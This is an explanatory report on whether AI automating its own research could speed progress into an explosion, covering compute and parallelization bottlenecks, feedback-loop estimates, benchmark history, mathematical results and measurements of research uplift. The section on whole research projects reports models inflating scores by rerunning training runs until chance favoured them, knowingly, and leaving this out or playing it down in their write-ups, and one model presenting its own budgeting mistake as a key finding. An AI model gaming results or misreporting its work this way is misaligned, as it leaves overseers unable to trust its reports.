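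Ord showed that a minimum time between generations rules out a singularity but still allows very fast progress. If a company has to finish one three-month training run before starting the next, it can complete at most four a year. If each new model were three times as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise 81-fold in a year, compared with roughly threefold a year recently.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways around the delay. A company can improve the same model repeatedly after pretraining, or use more efficient training to reach a given level of ability sooner. They found no direct evidence of how much either can reduce the delay. Companies may also choose not to shorten their training runs, because they can use the same efficiency gain to train a more capable model in the original three months.

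Adding chips doesn't solve the problem entirely, because some calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell calls this the "serial depth" of an experiment. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes faster chips or better methods. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers runs into the same difficulty. If two teams do exactly the same work, the second adds almost nothing.

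The standard equation partly allows for this by letting extra researchers add less than their share (a λ below 1), but each doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it, because they would have to design changes, try them and learn from the results, probably several times.

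He adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the ability to coordinate them. Suppose a company has 20 million AI researchers, but its tools can keep only 100,000 of them from duplicating one another's work. The other 19.9 million would add nothing until the tools improved.

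In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly the ability to coordinate researchers improves. If it grows as fast as the number of researchers, the usual conclusion about r still holds. If it grows more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows more slowly than technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out when inputs are fixed.

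AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell accepts that this could produce a large one-time jump. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although developers may learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

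Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He objects to forecasting one, and especially its date, from past growth rates alone. Nobody has estimated how quickly parallelization technology improves, so his argument adds serious uncertainty to forecasts but doesn't support predicting any particular delay.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

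Some sceptics argue that the feedback loop is much too weak, even if any single bottleneck were removed. The technologist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that it would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argued that OpenAI's own data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, and that each further gain in AI ability would speed up research less than the one before. He also expected faster progress to need exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find.

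Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, offer a way to check such claims. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can drive without more human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. To measure ability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

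- **Return to research effort:** how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to more effort. They take both efficiency and effort to have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
- **Effect of efficiency on ability:** about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, or 4.5 points for each doubling.
- **Effect of ability on research:** how much each additional ECI point raises research effort.

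If AI gains 4.5 points each time algorithms become twice as efficient, and the return on research effort is 1, then each point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to keep the doublings from slowing down. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles total effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. If each point adds more than 15%, the doublings come faster and faster.

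Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%. Cunningham and colleagues could not measure that directly, so they looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

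On this estimate, the loop needs to be a little less than twice as strong. Naam's figure is much higher, but the difference could come mostly from how much AI is helping. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They also note that people's labour is only part of research effort, so a fourfold gain in labour produces a smaller gain in research. The table shows what their formula gives for several possibilities. The one-third share comes from an estimate of the share of model development costs spent on researchers' salaries, and the two lower productivity gains are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

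| Productivity gain over 16 points | Share of research effort affected | Gain per ECI point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | All | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | One third | 3% | 5 times |
| 2 times | All | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times | All | 2% | 7 times |

Naam's range of 5 to 10 is therefore quite plausible as an average since early 2025, but the recent figure could be higher. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the recent gain was about 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is likely to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

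The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and effort grew at the same rate, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and a 9% gain would already exceed it. But research effort may have been growing faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower return to effort and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

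Garicano and Imas are right that progress takes more and more resources, but the feedback loop still sustains itself if AI increases research effort quickly enough to keep up. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, each ECI point takes about 17% more effective compute than the one before, and their 15% threshold already includes that increase.

Progress could also speed up even if the software loop stayed below the threshold. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which AI companies can use to buy more chips and data, relieving some of the bottlenecks. This wider loop has its own limits, including electricity, capital and public opposition. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

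In a METR research note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR later found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic. For now, the calculation supports the sceptics' view of the loop's average strength up to mid-2026, but it gives little reason to be confident that the loop will stay below the threshold.

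### Measurements that could settle the disagreement

The most useful measurement would be how much more research a company completes with each new model. For a few weeks, a company could give the new model to a random group of its researchers while the rest kept the old one. Dividing the percentage difference in output by the difference in ECI would give the gain per point, much more reliably than engineers' guesses about their own productivity. Gains that stayed near 3% per point would support Naam, while gains that rose past 15% would be strong evidence that the loop was close to sustaining itself.

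Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how much compute they have used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They want to know how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. There is no public data on how much is spent running those systems. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces.

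Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly varying how much compute research teams get. This would test whether a shortage of compute limits progress, and the test would be more informative if companies also varied the number of researchers. Because it would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI researchers in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped almost as much as doubling both, a fixed stock of chips would be much less of an obstacle.

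Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger the groups could get before that happens.

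## Obstacles once named as decisive and where each stands in late 2026

Shortages of chips, data or time could slow AI research even if AI did all of it well. Many sceptics had a more basic objection, that AI lacked some ability it would need to do research at all. At different times they named common sense, learning an idea from a few examples, and original mathematics. Researchers built tests for all of these, and by the end of September 2026 AI had passed them. But the same models still do badly when given a whole research project, and they don't learn a job by doing it for months, as a new employee does.

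### Common sense

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of many sentences like Terry Winograd's about the councilmen and the demonstrators, each with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. Levesque thought a program that got nearly all of them right would be doing what we call thinking when people do it.

A program that guesses scores 50%, and the best entrant in a 2016 competition scored 58%. By 2019, language models trained on similar sentences were scoring above 90%, nearly as well as people. The panellist who told Yudkowsky that no program would reach 80 or 90% within two years was narrowly right.

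Some of the sentences were easier than they looked. In "Lions eat zebras because they are predators," a program can pick the lions as "they" merely because "lion" and "predator" often appear near each other. For a second test, WinoGrande, researchers collected tens of thousands of new sentences and used a program to throw out those with such clues. GPT-4 still got 87.5% right in 2023, compared with 94% for people.

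So the high scores mostly reflect a real ability. A model can learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it down as rules, which AI researchers of the 1970s had no way to achieve. The scores don't show that it will use the knowledge whenever a task requires it, though that has improved too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), Ethan Mollick still finds important areas where AI falls well behind people, but the gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors.

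### Learning from a few examples

In 2019 François Chollet, who had argued two years earlier that an intelligence explosion was implausible, proposed that intelligence is how efficiently someone learns new skills, not how many they have. A program that has studied millions of chess games may play brilliantly but be unable to learn anything else. To measure intelligence in this sense, he made a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle has a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Knowing a lot doesn't help much, because every puzzle has its own rule. As models improved, Chollet and his colleagues released harder versions.

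| Version | What the solver faces | Early score | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Coloured grids with one hidden rule | 5% (2024) | Above 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Grids that combine several rules | Below 5% (2025) | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Small games without instructions | 0.43% (spring 2026) | 99.9% |

The 95% is GPT-6 Astra's score in Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, where Fable 5.1 has 90%. On ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The blogger Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. GPT-5.5 scored less than 0.5%, and about three months later GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, which Alberto called both scandalously good and scandalously bad. Extending that trend suggested that AI would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year. It did so in September, when OpenAI reported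 the 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

The number of moves matters because winning by trying every possible move would prove little. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence that a model can work out an unfamiliar situation on the spot, which is what Chollet meant by intelligence.

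Success on ARC's games is weaker evidence about research, because a game responds to every move at once and has a definite end. Companies can also train their models on similar games once a test becomes famous. Chollet's criterion for AGI was that people would no longer be able to invent tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI, and he never claimed that a high score would prove it. People can still invent such tasks, but each version of ARC has lasted less time than the one before. The first lasted about five years, the second about sixteen months and the third about six months.

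### Mathematics

Models used to be able to recall an enormous amount of mathematics without discovering any. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Patel remembers asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, only a couple of years earlier why a model trained on the literature of so many fields never connected two ideas to find something new.

In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a test made up of several hundred new problems written by mathematicians. Many would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models could solve about 2% of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected the hardest ones to resist AI for at least several years. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most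 forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems.

Someone already knows the answer to every FrontierMath problem. In 2026 AI also began to settle questions that nobody could answer.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably spaced square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement does much better. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

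The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about rules that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture was that if such a rule stretches or shrinks small volumes by the same factor everywhere, another rule of the same kind can always undo it. Two different inputs that give the same output refute this, because the output then does not determine the input. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped produce a counterexample in three dimensions. Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that people can check it extremely quickly but would be very unlikely to find it by brute force.

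In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Patel, the AI took 88 hours.

The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved in November. It dates from 1859 and implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the proof to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. The original proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Someone reading ten lines a minute without a break would need more than three years for the long version and about five days for the short one, so people could know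 that the hypothesis was true well before anyone understood why.

These results refute the argument, often attributed to Ada Lovelace, that machines can't originate anything. On a strict reading, they also fulfil Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1957 prediction that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, though nearly sixty years late.

Success in mathematics doesn't show that AI can do everything else people do. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson thought it would be one more benchmark. Models reached gold level in 2025, and in June 2026 Patel, in *Grant Sanderson*, called Sanderson's answer wise and correct. AI had become more generally capable, but it hadn't suddenly become able to do every job.

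Models are also unusually good at mathematics. Epoch AI calculates its capabilities index separately for different subjects, and Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the two scales are comparable, six points is a considerable gap, more than a third of the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 on the general index.

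Even in mathematics, proof is only part of the work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a productivity gain of about 50%, although AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Someone still has to think of theorems worth proving and reorganise the results until they are clear. If AI did its share instantly, a 50% gain would mean that people were still doing two-thirds of the original work. dynomight thinks old habits are part of the reason the gain isn't larger, and that mathematicians who planned their work around AI could go much faster.

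### Whole research projects

Epoch AI tested whether models could rediscover SDPO, a recent machine learning method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, tried to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI models, and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

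Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. The figure was 15% after correcting for Sol's method slowing training and excluding gains from chance. Sol also seems to have copied methods it had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Records of their reasoning show that they knew the reruns would have this effect. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would have to check everything such an AI researcher reported, which removes much of the benefit of having one.

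The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. The models had trouble carrying out an idea they already had, although people often say that AI can carry out ideas well but can't come up with them.

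Epoch gave no human researchers the same task, which is an important gap in the test. SDPO was a published success, and many competent people given 3,000 GPU-hours would find nothing. The 15% score therefore doesn't measure how far AI is from an ordinary researcher, though it does show that these models could not yet replace a good one.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on two questions from unpublished research, so no model could have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may be strict about their own subject, but they were also the people most likely to notice what was wrong.

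Models show similar results on ordinary office work at a research group. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded them on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but the ones they met may have been easier. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Astra had just reached human level on ARC-AGI-3, but in one pilot experiment it gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models.

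Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's general benchmark index, which evidently does not measure something that matters in practice. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious weakness in a researcher who has to decide what to improve.

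If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in one release. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. When the pass mark is 100%, a model can improve a lot with no visible effect and then take over several tasks in quick succession.

Some automated research has succeeded. The Japanese company Sakana AI built a system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers by itself. Sakana submitted three papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, and one passed peer review. *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026. Workshops have much lower standards than the main conference, so the result shows that AI can complete every stage of a modest project, not that it can do important work. Chan and colleagues cite a more impressive result from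 April 2026, in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. OpenAI has also said that GPT-5.6 Sol independently carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

These successes are consistent with the failures. In the safety problem, the systems could clearly tell whether one solution was better than another, and for the workshop paper, only one of three attempts had to satisfy reviewers. Epoch's models also had a clear measure, but they needed to separate real gains from luck and did not try to. The best systems can fail even at tasks with a definite answer. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

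### Learning on the job

New employees often become useful only after they learn what has gone wrong before, what their colleagues care about and which rules nobody follows. An AI model's weights stop changing when its training ends, so whatever it works out in one session is missing from the next unless someone saves it and gives it back. Nick Bostrom and Patel have both named learning on the job as a major missing ability. In 2025 Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing the next pupil written notes on what went wrong.

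Models do learn within a single task, because they can use everything in their context window, the text they can process at once. GPT-6 Astra's window holds about a million tokens, according to Journal du Net. The AI research tasks mentioned earlier took about 500,000 tokens for a run of up to eight hours, so at that rate the window holds roughly two working days' worth. OpenAI says Astra can also keep notes that carry over from one window to the next. These notes help, but they can't hold skill that no one can put into words, and Hubert Dreyfus was right that much of experts' skill is of this kind.

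When Patel pressed Amodei in February 2026 about models' inability to learn on the job, Amodei thought it probably didn't matter. Part of his argument, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, is that learning from the context window falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. Mowshowitz adds that, in practice, a model that did learn on the job would lose what it had learned when its maker replaced it two months later.

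Replacing models frequently could also substitute for learning on the job, since a company can train each new model on records of what the last one did. AI companies are especially well placed to do this for their own research because they have the records and the expertise to use them. A hospital or law firm can't retrain a leading model every few months on its own work. This obstacle is therefore probably more serious for automating all jobs than for an intelligence explosion, though it could still matter for a research project that depends on a year of accumulated experience.

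### Whether AI research will fall as mathematics did

Patel had long treated learning on the job as a reason to expect a slow transition, but changed position in the autumn of 2026, largely because of the results in mathematics. The new argument begins with an objection from Toby Ord, who had written in *Mathematics is more than proof* that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

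Patel argues that the same skill is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Working through thousands of minor ideas could be an excellent way to improve a model, because AI companies can use a better training recipe without knowing why it works. It would be a poor way to advance mathematics, since mathematicians want to understand, and a machine that settles one conjecture after another gives them only part of what they want.

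Patel's example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its central component, attention, lets a network draw directly on any part of a text. Many researchers had already seen that attention could carry information across long passages and make training easier to divide among chips. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a system that never tires and knows the whole literature might find many similar combinations. But the right pieces are easy to pick out in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would also have seen many other plausible combinations, and would have had to test them to learn that most of them failed.

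Those tests take much more computing than checking a proof, though perhaps less than critics assume. At 3,000 GPU-hours each, 10,000 attempts as large as the ones in Epoch's experiment would take 30 million GPU-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips could supply in under two weeks. A leading AI company can run a search of that size, but not 10,000 full training runs of three months each. The comparison with mathematics therefore holds only as far as small experiments predict what will work in a large model, and nobody has settled how far that is.

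Another difference is that rechecking a correct proof gives the same answer, while training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because of chance. If one useless method in a hundred looks good by luck, testing 10,000 useless methods will produce about a hundred false discoveries. Honest retesting would cut these to about one and take only a hundred more experiments, so chance need not be a great obstacle. But Epoch's models used reruns to hide the effect of chance instead of removing it. A company would need a separate check that its AI researchers could not manipulate, which would make Patel's comparison considerably stronger.

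Judgement about which ideas deserve a large experiment is harder to replace. In March 2026, before the change of mind, Patel pointed out in the introduction to the interview *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's model of the solar system, with circular orbits around the sun, made worse predictions than the older model with the earth at the centre. Anyone who had scored the two by accuracy would have rejected the better idea. Astronomers pursued it anyway, using judgement that nobody knows how to turn into a training signal. A search that kept only the winners of small experiments would likewise miss designs, such as the transformer, whose advantages appear mainly at a large scale.

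People who use the models every day mostly agree that the models lack judgement. The physicist Tilloy (2026), in *The short age of dragon riders*, finds the public models better than most theoretical physicists at most technical work, but worse than the best at asking good questions and getting out of dead ends. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the company's findings. Those who work on the later stages of training and on safety credited people with all of the key ideas. Some who work on pretraining said they had developed ideas jointly with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

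Tilloy doubts that the weakness will last, because models can now improve by solving new problems without more human examples. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers felt better than AI at picking ideas but was not at all sure of staying ahead for long. Chan and colleagues cite studies that already show some change, in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work and which next step was worth taking. Choosing among ideas is easier than coming up with them, but a company with far more ideas than chips to test them needs to do both, and AI that chose well would make every experiment more valuable.

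## Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research

A model that can't run a whole research project may still greatly speed up the people who do. Researchers call the factor by which AI help raises someone's output "uplift". Published estimates have gone from slightly below 1 in early 2025 to about 12 in October 2026. The models improved a great deal, but the estimates also measure different things. The highest ones come from people judging their own productivity, which they do badly.

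### Trials and surveys of programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the cleanest experiment so far on how much AI speeds up programmers. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for years, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Most of the programmers used an AI code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, they expected AI to make them 24% faster. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

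The slowdown was never a good guide to AI in general, because the developers already knew their projects thoroughly, and the models they used are now long out of date. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what they believed and what METR measured matters more, because it is a reason to discount every later figure that rests on people's own impressions.

A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. In the raw data, the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR (2026) judged the result unreliable because many people no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made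 the problem worse.

Suppose that half of a programmer's tasks take ten hours by hand and one hour with AI, and that the other half take ten hours either way. AI cuts the total time by 45%, but if the programmer submits only the second half to a trial, the trial will show no effect. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding people up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

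METR then surveyed 349 technical workers and published the results in May 2026. It asked separately about speed and value, because AI speeds up some work that people wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, a researcher can now build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on how METR asked the question.

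One of the value questions also covered other years. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is a little suspicious because METR's trial measured a slowdown in that period, although among different people. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

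### Anthropic's fourfold poll and eightfold code

AI companies' surveys of their own staff were cruder. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

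In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt uses the most demanding of several possible meanings of a fourfold productivity gain, which he calls serial labour acceleration. It means that Anthropic would do at least as well without any AI help if every employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. This would be worth far more than quadrupling the staff, because people have to coordinate and wait for one another. It is also a much stronger claim than saying that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, because people choose work that suits the tools they have.

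Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic had anything like a fourfold gain in this sense and guessed 1.55. He also gave a rough formula for what such a gain would do:

pace of algorithmic research = L^0.55 · C^0.45

L is the serial labour acceleration, and C is the factor by which compute for experiments has grown. If C stays at 1 and L is 4, algorithmic research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace of progress would take an L of about 5.3.

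The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour, and doubling overall progress would then require an L of 3.7 or 21, respectively. A company could therefore have a very large uplift and still be some way from doubling its progress, which is why Anthropic could report a fourfold gain in the spring of 2026 and also say that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace.

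In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* added a measurement that did not depend on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

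Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, worked out how much research uplift an eightfold increase implies. Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model,

U = M^β,

where U is uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that people used to spend coding. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

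The simplest model assumes an elasticity of 1 between code and other work. Kwa found that other values hardly change the answer:

| Elasticity | How much faster AI must have made coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend less time coding. Their code output could then have grown eightfold only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free most of their day for thinking. If code can readily replace other work, researchers will code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup would explain the eightfold increase. Uplift is about 2.8 in both cases. If AI is assumed to help less with the most important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

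Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The weakest assumption is that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2024. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. Correcting for it reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Much of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on one another, which nobody would have written by hand. People may simply enjoy producing code with AI.

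Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, so wordier code can't explain most of the later rise to eight times. This is a fair answer about wordiness but not about useless code, which people could produce more of as code gets easier to write. If half of the 4.4-fold output were worthless, uplift would be about 1.5.

Anthropic also reported results from Claude working alone. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the same training run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But nobody had tuned the starting code, so it had many easy gains left. In July METR tried a similar task in which the easy gains were gone, using a public contest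 where volunteers had cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models each had up to $10,000 to improve a recent record. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training 1.5% faster. People had been spending about $2,500 worth of time for each 1%, which is less than the model's cost per 1% if it used the full budget.

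The safety research problem on which AI systems beat human experts in April had a similar limit. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between a poor solution and an ideal one in a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

### How much OpenAI's agents finish

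OpenAI began publishing its own figures in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents were running for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, whereas in June they ran for less time than people worked. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI pointed out that researchers also had more compute by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Running time measures how much agents are used rather than what they achieve, since eight hours without progress counts as much as eight hours spent solving the problem.

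OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came closer to measuring achievement. It gives the estimated share of researchers' tasks that agents finished without help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents finished 79% of tasks that involved watching over a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a success rate of 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests, a weak result in work that reinforcement learning needs more of.

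Researchers chose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warned that their choices may have changed. The rise overstates the models' improvement if researchers learned what agents are good at, and understates it if they became more willing to hand over harder work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is still much too weak to sustain itself, uses these figures to challenge METR's time horizons, arguing that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks and that the gap is widening. A rough calculation supports part of this. Fitting METR's type of curve to the four percentages in the table gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. On METR's tasks, the horizon had been doubling about every three months and was already beyond 16 hours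 in the spring.

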